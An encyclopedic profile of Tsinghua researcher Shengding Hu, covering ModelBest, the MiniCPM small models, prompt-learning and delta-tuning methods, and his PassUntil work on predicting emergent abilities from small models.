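# Shengding Hu: doctoral research at Tsinghua, ModelBest and MiniCPM

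## Shengding Hu, his Tsinghua laboratory and ModelBest

Shengding Hu studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to write by predicting text. He did his doctoral work in the natural language processing group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, under Maosong Sun and Zhiyuan Liu. He led MiniCPM, a family of small language models that the group built with ModelBest, a Beijing company with roots in the same laboratory. In *MiniCPM* (2024), Hu, Tu and colleagues reported that versions with 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters performed comparably to models with 7 to 13 billion.

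Hu's work bears on a problem in forecasting AI progress. Developers can estimate fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text before they pay to train it. It is much harder for them to estimate which tasks it will be able to do, because some abilities, known as emergent abilities, seem absent in small models and then appear suddenly above a certain size. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, journalists and members of Congress have also taken up the idea, often with some confusion about what the term means. In 2023 Hu and his co-authors proposed PassUntil, a way of measuring very small success rates, to predict some of these abilities from small models. MiniCPM also matters to forecasters, because if a model that fits on a phone can do what recently took one several times its size, parameter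 counts are a poor guide to who can run a capable system.

### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and researchers write the parameter count as $N$. The MiniCPM counts exclude the word-embedding tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers before the main computation begins. Excluding them makes little difference to the count for a very large model, but they can be a sizeable share of a small model's parameters.

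Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model works through a very large corpus, predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The measure of failure is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is usually

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

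the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. At one half the loss would be about 0.69, so lower is better.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates loss or performance to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. One common form for model size is

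$$L(N) = L_\infty + aN^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.1, a model with ten times the parameters would shed about a fifth of the loss above $L_\infty$. Developers train a series of small models, fit the constants, and read off the expected loss of a model they have not yet built. The formula is only as good as the assumption that the larger model will follow the same curve, and it gives an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower its loss by getting better at common phrases while its arithmetic stays as bad as before.

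After pretraining a model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task or kind of data. Standard fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each task needs its own full copy of the model. In his first work on language models, including the software library OpenPrompt and the research on what his group calls delta tuning, Hu looked for ways to adapt them with less computation and storage.

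### Education and first papers

Hu's homepage lists academic excellence awards for each academic year from 2016–17 to 2018–19, two scholarships from the same period, and an earlier silver medal in a national secondary-school physics competition. The dates fit an undergraduate degree begun in 2016, but the homepage doesn't give his undergraduate department or the dates of his studies. In the summer of 2019 he visited Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, where he worked under Jian Tang.

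Hu wrote *Graph Policy Network for Transferable Active Learning on Graphs* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) with co-authors including Tang and Liu. The paper uses reinforcement learning to train a system that chooses which points in a network of linked data are most worth labelling by hand, and that can be applied to networks it has not seen. Hu also joined a widely used survey of graph neural networks, which are models for linked data. He is not listed on the 2018 version, *Graph Neural Networks* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2018), but the 2020 journal version appears in *Shengding Hu*, a list of his publications on the bibliography site csauthors.

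Hu probably began his doctorate in Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology in autumn 2020. His university email address in the graph-learning paper ends in 20, apparently for the year he enrolled. He also called himself a fourth-year student on a homepage whose latest news entries date from February 2024, which points to the same year. llmpeople, a third-party directory that draws on a later version of his homepage, describes him as a final-year student, but there is no public record of when he graduated.

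Hu's interests changed during those years. In a third-year biography on his Underline conference speaker page, *Shengding Hu*, he wrote about "discovering and understanding" the capabilities of large language models and improving them further, but a year later his homepage focused on scale.

### THUNLP, ModelBest and OpenBMB

The Tsinghua group, THUNLP, is much older than large language models. In the 2000s its students wrote theses on subjects such as Chinese word segmentation, the task of finding where words begin and end in a script without spaces. Liu was one of these students. According to Tsinghua University's *People* (2013), an old staff list, he joined the group in 2006, graduated in 2011 with a thesis on extracting keywords from documents, and stayed on. Sun, Hu's other supervisor, had supervised Liu.

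Sun and Liu now lead the group together. Sun, the senior of the two, headed the computer science department from 2007 to 2010, according to labindex, a directory of AI laboratories. Liu was an associate professor when Tsinghua University last updated his page in June 2023. According to labindex's *Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远)*, he became a full professor in 2025 and led CPM-1 and CPM-2, large pretrained models that preceded MiniCPM and were part of a collaboration with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

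ModelBest is the brand name of Beijing Mianbi Intelligent Technology (面壁智能), which came out of the Tsinghua laboratory in August 2022. Gasgoo's *ModelBest Completes New Financing Round of Hundreds of Millions of Yuan* names Liu as co-founder and chief scientist, and Li Dahai as co-founder and chief executive. Li had been a partner and chief technology officer at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

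Liu supervises doctoral students at the university and sets scientific direction at a company that develops models with some of them. ModelBest's 2024 technology presentation, *端侧通用人工智能大模型发展趋势及技术解析*, describes a training corpus that drew on data from Zhihu and material THUNLP had built up over forty years. ModelBest also announced the decision on free commercial use of MiniCPM as a joint one with the Tsinghua laboratory and OpenBMB, their open-source community. Hu is listed first on the MiniCPM paper, and Li, Liu and Sun are listed last.

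That paper lists Hu's affiliation as Tsinghua, and no source gives him a job title at ModelBest. He was a doctoral student leading a project in which a company had a direct commercial interest. This is common in the field, but it means the favourable comparisons between MiniCPM and its rivals come partly from people with a stake in the result.

ModelBest and THUNLP founded OpenBMB (Open Lab for Big Model Base) to build foundation models and the systems around them, and they release much of their joint work through it. ModelBest describes OpenBMB as offering a library of pretrained models, and also tools that speed up training, fine-tuning and running models with more than ten billion parameters. The tools include OpenPrompt and OpenDelta, which Hu co-authored, so outside developers could use the software from his early papers.

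ModelBest's argument for small models starts from the cost of large ones. Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ModelBest assumed that the number of chips grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need four million chips. The company put this at nearly ten times the whole production of 2023 and forty times the largest cluster at the time. ModelBest acknowledged that the calculation is a simplification. Larger models usually train on more text, so computation tends to grow faster than the parameter count, and the number of chips also depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. The calculation is more useful as an illustration of why a company without that kind of money might try another approach than as a forecast.

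ModelBest instead proposes to raise what it calls knowledge density, a model's ability divided by the number of parameters that take part in its computation. In 2024 the company estimated that this density had doubled every eight months over the previous four years. As evidence, it compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, with models of about 2 billion parameters that it judged equally able in 2024. This roughly matches the estimate, since going from 175 billion to 2 billion parameters takes between six and seven halvings, or one about every seven and a half months.

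ModelBest's website gives a much faster rate, with the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halving every 3.3 months. At that rate the required model shrinks by a factor of about twelve in a year, compared with nearly three if halving takes eight months. ModelBest measures density by how large a reference model, such as MiniCPM, would have to be to match the model in question. Either figure depends on which tests are used to measure ability and which models are compared, and a model that does well on public tests may still fall short on harder or less familiar work. Forecasters can conclude that small models have improved quickly, but they should be more cautious about using either rate in a projection.

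ModelBest has grown considerably since Hu's first MiniCPM release. The models had passed 24 million downloads by February 2026, when CnTechPost's *AI firm ModelBest raises multi-million yuan round led by China Telecom* (2026) reported that they were being used in cars, phones and household devices. In August the company began the supervised preparation that Chinese regulators require before a stock-market listing. Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) noted that ModelBest could become the first developer of large language models to seek a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market under special rules for unprofitable technology companies.

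### What Hu said he was aiming for

Hu wrote on his early 2024 homepage that he wanted to build "scalable" solutions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By scalable he meant that a solution should improve simply with more computation and data. This standard would rule out methods that help small models but stop helping large ones. His interest in small models fits this aim, because he and his colleagues presented their MiniCPM experiments partly as a way to find, with less computation, training methods that would carry over to larger models.

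Scaling laws came first on his list, with the aim of making the growth of language models' ability measurable and predictable. Hu also expected developers to run short of pretraining data and to move on to tasks beyond human ability, so he thought it important to develop "scalable oversight and dynamic evaluation". Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, such as a proof that no human understands. His homepage gives no method for this, and no title in the csauthors list of at least 43 papers mentions oversight. The list does include work on evaluation, with tests of Olympiad-level science problems and of very long texts.

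Hu's homepage had a separate heading for data, under which he listed pretraining data, human expert data and synthetic data, meaning text that models generate. He wrote that data is all you need for AGI, which is in slight tension with his remark that pretraining data was running out. Presumably he expected the other kinds to make up the shortfall, but the homepage gives no estimate of how much they could supply.

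He also believed that we will not have achieved AGI until a model can conduct scientific research independently, and he regarded everything else on the list as contributing to that goal. This is a demanding condition, because the model would have to do more than give good answers to questions that people have already framed. Hu gave no date for when it would be met.

The homepage ends its account of his interests with a formula for intelligence:

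$$I := -\int_{\mathcal{P}} E_0\,\frac{\mathrm{d}E}{E}.$$

Here $I$ is the amount of intelligence, $E$ is information entropy, $E_0$ is the entropy before the intelligence is applied, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the joint probability of the information over the world. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the outcome is certain and rises as more outcomes become about equally likely. In this formula, intelligence is the reduction of uncertainty.

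Hu does not explain how to carry out the integral over $\mathcal{P}$. On the simplest reading, $E_0$ is a constant and the entropy falls from $E_0$ to some final value $E_1$, which gives

$$I = E_0 \ln\frac{E_0}{E_1}.$$

For a given starting point, each halving of the uncertainty then earns the same credit, and the credit is larger for problems that were initially more uncertain. The expression also grows without limit as $E_1$ approaches zero, so a system that removed all uncertainty from even a trivial question would count as infinitely intelligent. That would be a serious fault in a working definition, but Hu writes that the expression only states a belief that is "neither rigorous nor verified".

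## Adapting pretrained models with prompts and few trained parameters, 2021–2023

When Hu turned to language models in 2021, the largest had become impractical to adapt in the usual way, by fine-tuning all their parameters for each task. At two bytes per parameter, one fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and a company with twenty tasks would need twenty copies. Training needs still more memory, because the algorithm keeps running records for every parameter it adjusts. Hu and his Tsinghua colleagues first worked on prompts, which let a model do a new task with few or no labelled examples, and then on methods that train only a small fraction of the parameters.

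### A news story, a template and a verbalizer

Prompt-learning relies on the fact that a pretrained model can already fill in missing words. Suppose the task is to sort news stories by topic, and one headline reads "Owners sell stake in cup-winning club". A template wraps the headline in a sentence with a gap:

> A ____ news: Owners sell stake in cup-winning club.

The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, and a verbalizer maps those words to labels. The simplest verbalizer uses only the name of each label, so the story is classified as sport if "sports" is more probable than "business" or "politics".

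This discards a lot of information. In a hypothetical example, the model gives "football" a probability of 0.20, "league" 0.09, "business" 0.05 and "sports" 0.04. The simple verbalizer compares only "business" and "sports", so it labels the story as business, even though the model gave far more probability to words about sport.

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*, gave each label many words instead of one. They looked up the label's name in Related Words, an online knowledge base that links words by relevance, and collected the words linked to it. For sports, these include "gymnastics", "cycling" and "soccer". In the invented example, the average for "sports", "football" and "league" is 0.11. If "market" has 0.03 and "finance" 0.01, the average for the business words is 0.03, so the story is classified as sports.

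Words from a knowledge base are noisy (the list for politics includes "aristotle"), so Hu and his co-authors filtered them. They ran the template over 200 unlabelled texts, recorded each word's probability in the gap, and discarded the half with the lowest average probability, reasoning that the model's predictions for rare words are unreliable. A second filter compared how the probabilities of each word and each label's name varied across the 200 texts. It removed words that varied more like the other labels' names than their own label's, such as "physiology", which belongs to science but may also fit a story about sport. Even the smallest word list still had more than 100 entries after both filters.

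Some words are also likelier than others whatever the story is about. To correct for this, the method divides each word's probability by its average over the unlabelled texts. When there are no labelled examples to learn from, the score for label $y$ is proportional to

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|V_y|}\sum_{v\in V_y}\frac{P(v\mid x)}{P_0(v)},$$

where $V_y$ is the label's set of words, $P(v\mid x)$ is the probability of word $v$ in the gap for story $x$, and $P_0(v)$ is its average probability. When there are a few labelled examples, the method drops the correction and the rarity filter, and learns a weight for each word instead.

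The tests used RoBERTa-large, a fill-in-the-blank model from Facebook, on three topic datasets and two datasets of positive and negative reviews. The table shows the percentage of texts labelled correctly on AG's News (four topics) and a set of Yahoo questions (ten topics).

| Labelled examples per topic | AG's News: fine-tuning | AG's News: one word per label | AG's News: widened verbalizer | Yahoo: fine-tuning | Yahoo: one word per label | Yahoo: widened verbalizer |
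|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 75.1 | 84.8 | – | 45.4 | 61.6 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 11.1 | 54.2 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 37.9 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 25.3 | 62.4 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 43.8 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| 20 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 54.2 | 67.2 | 68.9 |

With one example per topic, fine-tuning did no better than guessing, and most of the improvement over fine-tuning came from using a prompt at all. The widened verbalizer added a smaller gain, which shrank with more examples. Across all five datasets, it made an average of 17.8% fewer errors than the best rival method with one example per label, 10.3% fewer with five and 7.4% fewer with ten. On the two review datasets, the gains were small even with one example per label, and rival methods scored slightly higher with twenty.

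The knowledge base was useful only after the correction for common words, which mattered more than either filter. With no labelled examples, the widened verbalizer scored only 55.5% on AG's News before any clean-up, far worse than using one word per label. The correction alone raised this to 81.4%, and the two filters added another 3.4 points.

The paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2022, with Hu as the first of eight authors. According to the paper, he designed the methods and ran the experiments, and Ning Ding helped write it. Ding, a fellow Tsinghua student, became one of Hu's most frequent collaborators, and they wrote at least seven papers together. At the same conference, Ganqu Cui presented another verbalizer, with Hu as second author. It learns a typical numerical pattern for each label from labelled examples, so it needs neither a hand-picked word nor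 a knowledge base.

### OpenPrompt

In 2021 researchers often tried out prompts by patching code written for ordinary fine-tuning, which made their results hard to reproduce. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2021) built a common library, *OpenPrompt*, to replace these patches. Ding, Hu and Weilin Zhao were equal first authors.

OpenPrompt splits the process into parts that a user can change separately: the pretrained model, the code that cuts text into tokens, the template, the verbalizer and the training procedure. A researcher can keep the news template above and swap in another model, or keep the model and try a wider verbalizer. The library supports models that fill gaps, predict the next word, or turn one text into another. This lets users try a method outside its original setting, for example by applying prefix-tuning, which was designed for generating text, to classification.

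Templates are written in a small language of their own, which lets a user specify that the software must not shorten a headline when the text is too long, or mark some words of the template as "soft". A soft word is a list of numbers that training can adjust freely and that need not match any real word. A developer can save storage by freezing the whole model and training only the soft words. The few-shot experiments with the widened verbalizer had trained the entire model, so they reduced the need for labelled data but not for storage.

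### Delta tuning

Soft prompts were one of many methods that froze most of a model's parameters. *Delta Tuning* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) grouped these methods under the name "delta tuning", after the mathematical symbol for a change. Hu was the seventh of twenty authors. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2023.

"Delta Tuning" sorts methods that train few parameters into three classes. Addition-based methods insert new parameters, such as soft prompts or adapters (small layers placed between the model's own). Specification-based methods choose some existing parameters to train. For example, BitFit trains only the constants that layers add to their outputs, about 0.1% or less of a model's parameters. Reparameterization-based methods use a small set of numbers to describe a change to a much larger block of parameters. The best known is low-rank adaptation,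 or LoRA, which Edward Hu (not Shengding Hu) and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, or grids of numbers. Take a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16,777,216 entries. Fine-tuning would adjust all of them. LoRA freezes $W$ and uses

$$W' = W + AB,$$

where $A$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $B$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The product $AB$ is as large as $W$, but training adjusts only $2 \times 4096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$ numbers, 256 times fewer. The number 8 is the rank. It limits the change to eight independent directions, so LoRA works well only if the task needs a fairly simple change. Stored at two bytes per number, the update takes 128 kilobytes instead of 32 megabytes. The saving in computation is much smaller, because every training example still has to pass through the frozen matrix.

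The researchers compared these methods with full fine-tuning on more than 100 language tasks. Full fine-tuning did best on average, with adapters and LoRA close behind and soft prompts well behind. Full fine-tuning also took the fewest training steps to converge, and soft prompts took by far the most, so a method that trains very few parameters can still take a long time to train. Larger models converged faster.

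The methods also differed less in performance on larger models. Training less than 0.008% of the parameters in such models was enough for "promising" adaptation, according to *Hai-Tao Zheng's team makes new progress in large-scale pre-trained language models*, a news feature Ding wrote for Tsinghua's Shenzhen graduate school (SIGS). That is a weaker claim than matching full fine-tuning. The team also found that combining methods could improve performance, and that users could transfer what a model had learned on one task to others by sharing the small trained part.

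### Searching for the best places to train

Delta tuning requires choosing which modules to add to a model and where. A large model has hundreds of possible places, and people usually choose by rule of thumb, such as one adapter per layer. Hu, Zhen Zhang and colleagues automated the choice in *Sparse Structure Search for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2022), which the NeurIPS machine-learning conference published that year as *Sparse Structure Search for Delta Tuning*. Hu and Zhang were joint first authors.

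Their method begins by putting a candidate module at every possible place. Each has a gate that is open with probability $p_i$, and the layer computes

$$H^{\text{out}} = m(H^{\text{in}}) + z_i\Delta_i,$$

where $m$ is the frozen layer, $\Delta_i$ is the module's contribution and $z_i$ is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. An on-off switch gives a training algorithm no slope to follow, so the search replaces it with a smooth approximation. It then trains the modules on one part of the data and adjusts the gates on another, so that a module cannot earn its place by memorising examples.

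Left alone, the search would tend to open ever more gates. To prevent this, the method moves a single threshold that raises or lowers all the probabilities together, until the expected number of trained parameters fits the budget $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\sum_i p_i\,|\delta_i| \le \mathcal{B},$$

where $|\delta_i|$ is the number of parameters in module $i$. At the end the algorithm keeps the set of modules with the highest total probability that fits the budget, and trains them again from scratch.

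The chosen structures kept 99% of full fine-tuning's performance on GLUE and 98% on SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, while training 0.01% of the parameters, which would be 100,000 in a model with a billion. A small drop in score can still mean a larger rise in errors. If fine-tuning scored 90, keeping 99% would mean scoring 89.1, with about 9% more errors. Hu and colleagues' structures also outperformed hand-designed ones while training about a fifth as many parameters, and their advantage grew when even fewer were trained. The search takes extra computation, since each step needs several passes through the model, but structures found on one task also worked on others, so a developer can use the results of one search for many tasks.

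*OpenDelta* (2023), with Hu as first author and Ding and Zhao among his co-authors, turned this research into a general tool. Earlier software built each tuning method into a particular model's code, so every new model required additional work. OpenDelta attaches the trainable modules without changing the model's code, so it can handle models its developers had never seen.

LoRA has the clearest continuing use of the techniques in this section. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A survey on LoRA of large language models*, rank it among the best-performing parameter-efficient methods and describe a fast-growing literature on it. Research on the wider family also remains active, and *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reviews it in a twenty-page journal article. Verbalizers are less needed now that a user can ask a chatbot for the topic of a story,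 though some multiple-choice tests still compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers.

### Scale and the choice of method

*Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning* (Su, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined why the choice of tuning method seemed to matter less in large models. Hu was the sixth of its twelve authors. They compared soft prompts, BitFit, adapters, LoRA and full fine-tuning in three model families on 11 tasks, including sentiment, question answering and summarisation. They ran each parameter-efficient method three times and measured the spread between methods as the standard deviation of their average scores.

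The spread fell in every family as the models grew. It went from 5.08 to 2.65 points between the smallest and largest versions of BERT, and from 2.75 to 1.72 in T5. In BLOOM, it fell from 3.46 points at 560 million parameters to 2.50 at 7.1 billion. A spread of 2.5 points is still large enough to matter to a developer. Part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since methods that all score close to the maximum have less room to differ.

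Methods differ in where they put the trained parameters and how many they use, so Su and colleagues tested the two separately. They first placed a fixed number of trainable parameters at random throughout a model and repeated this with different layouts. In this test, which used three tasks, the layout made less difference in larger models. The number of trained parameters still mattered, but larger models tended to need fewer to match full fine-tuning. Below a minimum number, a model did no better than guessing, and this minimum was nearly the same across tasks for a given model.

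This result weakens the case for the structure search Hu had worked on. If a random layout does almost as well as a carefully chosen one in a large enough model, searching for the best layout would bring little improvement, except perhaps at the very small budgets where his method had its greatest advantage. A natural conclusion would have been that model size deserved more study than module design. That may help explain why Hu turned to predicting how abilities grow with scale, but this is an inference, as he has not given a reason.

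There are other plausible explanations. The OpenPrompt paper had noted in 2021 that training only the prompt could match full fine-tuning in a model with 10 billion parameters, so Hu already knew that scale mattered. He was also becoming interested in what models could already do. In 2023 he and five co-authors collected 2,365 questions with false premises, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?", and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples taught models to reject such questions. They concluded that the models already had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. His third-year biography on Underline lists the widened verbalizer and OpenPrompt as past work. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, probably drew him in the same direction as much of the field.

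## Predicting the abilities of larger models from small ones, 2023–2024

By 2023 developers could predict a larger model's loss from a series of small ones, but its scores on particular tasks often seemed to follow no curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, since updated) gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei, Tay and colleagues had concluded in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that extrapolating from smaller models was not enough to predict emergent abilities.

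In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues suspected that small models were improving all along, but by amounts too small for ordinary tests to detect. OpenAI had already reported predicting some of GPT-4's results with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, but had not published its method. Hu and his eleven co-authors presented their work as the first open attempt at such predictions.

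### Sampling until an answer passes

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An ordinary test takes one answer per question. If a model solves each question once in 40,000 attempts, it will almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions, and so will a model that succeeds ten times as often.

PassUntil keeps sampling instead. The model generates an answer, and a program checks it before the model generates another. This continues until $r$ answers have passed, where $r$ is usually 1 or 2. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is

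$$PU = \frac{r}{K}.$$

A model that first succeeds on its 40,000th attempt therefore scores 0.000025. The team capped attempts at 10,000 for programming problems and 100,000 for other tasks. The "infinite resolution" of the title would require unlimited computation.

Sampling takes into account every way a model can produce a passing answer. The probability that the model gives to one reference answer would miss some of these, because a programming problem has many correct solutions and a model can build even a single string from different tokens.

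The method only works where guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. Lucky guesses can also be a problem on tasks that aren't multiple choice, such as Emoji Movie, in which the model has to name a film from a row of emojis. The team removed nine of its 50 questions, including those whose film titles were common words such as "it", because a very weak model could produce these by chance.

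Hu and colleagues proved that $r/K$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the success rate that makes the observed result most probable. They did not discuss its bias. When $r$ is 1 and the true rate is $p$, the average estimate without a cap is

$$\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

For a true rate of 0.01, the average estimate is about 0.047, nearly five times too high, because a lucky early pass gives a very large estimate. Waiting for two passes reduces the average to about 0.019. A standard correction, $(r-1)/(K-1)$, is right on average but needs at least two passes. The uncorrected estimate has a larger relative error for weaker models, so it would make improvement with size look slower than it is.

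It is unclear how much this affected the published results. An appendix table gives the success rates of six models on two programming problems, and every rate is a multiple of 1/1,600. One, 0.796875, equals 1,275 passes in 1,600 attempts. Stopping after one or two passes could not produce that rate, so the team may have used a fixed number of attempts for at least some of its measurements, which would avoid the bias.

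### From a law for loss to a law for tasks

To predict success rates, Hu and colleagues started from the scaling law for loss. The probability that a model gives to the correct token is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, and the probability of a whole answer is the product over its tokens. If the loss on token $i$ is $L_{0i} + c_iN^{-\alpha_i}$, then

$$PU \approx \prod_i \exp\left(-c_iN^{-\alpha_i} - L_{0i}\right).$$

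They then assumed that a sufficiently capable model would get every token right, which makes each $L_{0i}$ zero, and that the loss on every token falls at the same rate, so there is only one $\alpha$. The product becomes

$$PU = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha}), \qquad c = \sum_i c_i.$$

Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

$$\ln(-\ln PU) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N.$$

A forecaster can fit this line to small models and extend it to larger ones. The derivation also assumes that a law established for average loss holds for individual tokens, and that one way of writing the answer is much more likely than any other, which is doubtful for computer programs.

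Under the formula, steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Multiplying its size by ten raises the success rate to about 0.3%, a second tenfold increase raises it to 5.5%, and a third to 23%. Ordinary tests would detect little or nothing until the third increase, so the ability would seem new.

### Predicting a model with 2.4 billion parameters

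The team trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, keeping their proportions similar. They trained the first series only on code and the second on a mixture of code and general text. Each model was trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by an influential earlier study. The loss in both series fell according to a scaling law.

Hu and colleagues then used the six smaller models to predict how the largest would do. They chose HumanEval (164 programming problems with automatic tests), Emoji Movie, and Date Understanding (questions about calendar dates).

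The team first fitted a single line to the average success rate on each task. This can be inaccurate when some questions are much harder than others. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while on another it rose from zero to 0.8%. The easy problem soon has little room to improve, just as models begin to solve the hard one. The team therefore also fitted a curve to each question and averaged the predictions. If a question had too few passing answers to fit a curve, they estimated its success rate from the model's loss on the reference answer.

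| Task and model series | Measured success rate | Prediction from one line | Prediction question by question | Error, question by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.2608% | 0.2381% | 0.3112% | 19% |

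The abstract gives only the 0.05% error, the smallest of the four. Even with 1,600 attempts per problem, sampling noise would probably move the measured score by several times that much, so the close agreement must have been partly luck. On Emoji Movie, fitting each question separately gave a worse prediction than the single line, which had missed by only 9%.

Three of the four predictions are still good, and some of the success rates were too low for an ordinary test to measure well. But the largest model had only 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest and used about 2.5 times the computation. A developer deciding whether to pay for a model a hundred times larger would have to extrapolate much further. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested models of 10 billion parameters or more and could not predict every task.

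### Accelerated emergence

Some tasks did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight "unnatural" in-context learning tasks, in which a model must infer an odd rule from four examples. In one task, the model must rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and in another it must treat a minus sign as a plus. These rules are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

On five of the eight tasks, the plot of $\ln(-\ln PU)$ against $\ln N$ bent downwards. The team defined this concave curve as accelerated emergence. Success rises smoothly as model size increases, but faster than the task law predicts. A convex curve means that growth slows relative to the law.

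The evidence is thin, because each task had only 20 questions and the curves had at most seven points. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never passed, even in 100,000 attempts, so those curves had even fewer points. According to the appendix, the arithmetic task showed inverse scaling, meaning larger models did worse, although it appears to be one of the five tasks counted as concave.

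A popular explanation for sudden abilities was that they require several steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that this produces the opposite curve if each step follows the task law. For a chain of steps,

$$F(N) = \ln(-\ln PU) = \ln\sum_i c_iN^{-\alpha_i}.$$

The slope of $F$ against $\ln N$ is minus a weighted average of the exponents $\alpha_i$, where each weight is that step's share of the sum. As models grow, the quickly improving steps take up less of the sum and the slow ones take up more, so the average exponent falls and progress slows. The second derivative is the weighted variance of the exponents, which cannot be negative, so the curve is convex. Having many steps is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate, though a multi-step task could still accelerate if a single step did.

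### Competing circuits

Hu and colleagues suggested instead that a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can solve the same task. If each circuit follows the task law and the best one determines the result, then

$$F(N) = \min_i\left(\ln c_i - \alpha_i\ln N\right).$$

The minimum of several straight lines is always concave. (The paper calls this majority voting, but the formula takes the single best circuit.)

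In a hypothetical example, a memorising circuit starts with a success rate of 0.0045% and improves slowly as the model grows, with an exponent of 0.05. A circuit that has learned the general rule starts below 0.0001% but improves faster, with an exponent of 0.3. In a model 100 times larger, the memorising circuit would succeed about 0.04% of the time and the general one about 3%. A forecast based only on the smallest models would follow the memorising circuit and underestimate the larger model's success rate by a factor of more than 80.

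The team found that a smoothed version with two circuits fitted the data better than the task law did, as expected, since it has four adjustable numbers instead of two. They called their test of the hypothesis superficial and noted that they had only fitted the accelerating curves and had not predicted any.

The hypothesis also underlies Hu's clearest published safety warning, that accelerated emergence "might go out of control when the model gets larger". In an ethical statement, Hu and colleagues added that a curve fitted to the early stages of an ability could fail once a stronger, unknown circuit took over, and they called for research into how models work internally. They did not name any dangerous ability or show one accelerating. Their practical concern does not depend on circuits, because extending a straight line from the early part of a concave curve will underestimate larger models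 whatever causes the curve.

A few months later, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied competing circuits more directly. Hu was the second of its five authors. They trained very small models to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Models on this task can show grokking, in which they first memorise the training examples and only much later learn the rule. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn the rule. A model with a hidden size of 64 (the length of its internal lists of numbers) learned it almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000.

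Larger models can also memorise more, and Huang and colleagues used the two trends to explain double descent, in which performance improves, worsens and then improves again as models grow. A very small model cannot memorise all its examples, so it has to learn some of the rule. A somewhat larger one can memorise them all, so it does not need to learn the rule. In a still larger model, the general circuit becomes more efficient than memorising and takes over. With 2,600 examples, performance on new sums fell to zero at hidden sizes between 24 and 40. The team predicted that a harder rule would make the dip more pronounced, and an experiment with squared sums confirmed this.

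Huang and colleagues then mixed the addition task with subtraction problems whose answers were random, so the model could only memorise them. The models failed at new addition problems until they were about 1,570 times larger than a model that could learn addition alone. Giving each task its own parameters reduced the size needed. They suggested that pretraining has a similar effect, because a language model must store many facts while it learns general skills.

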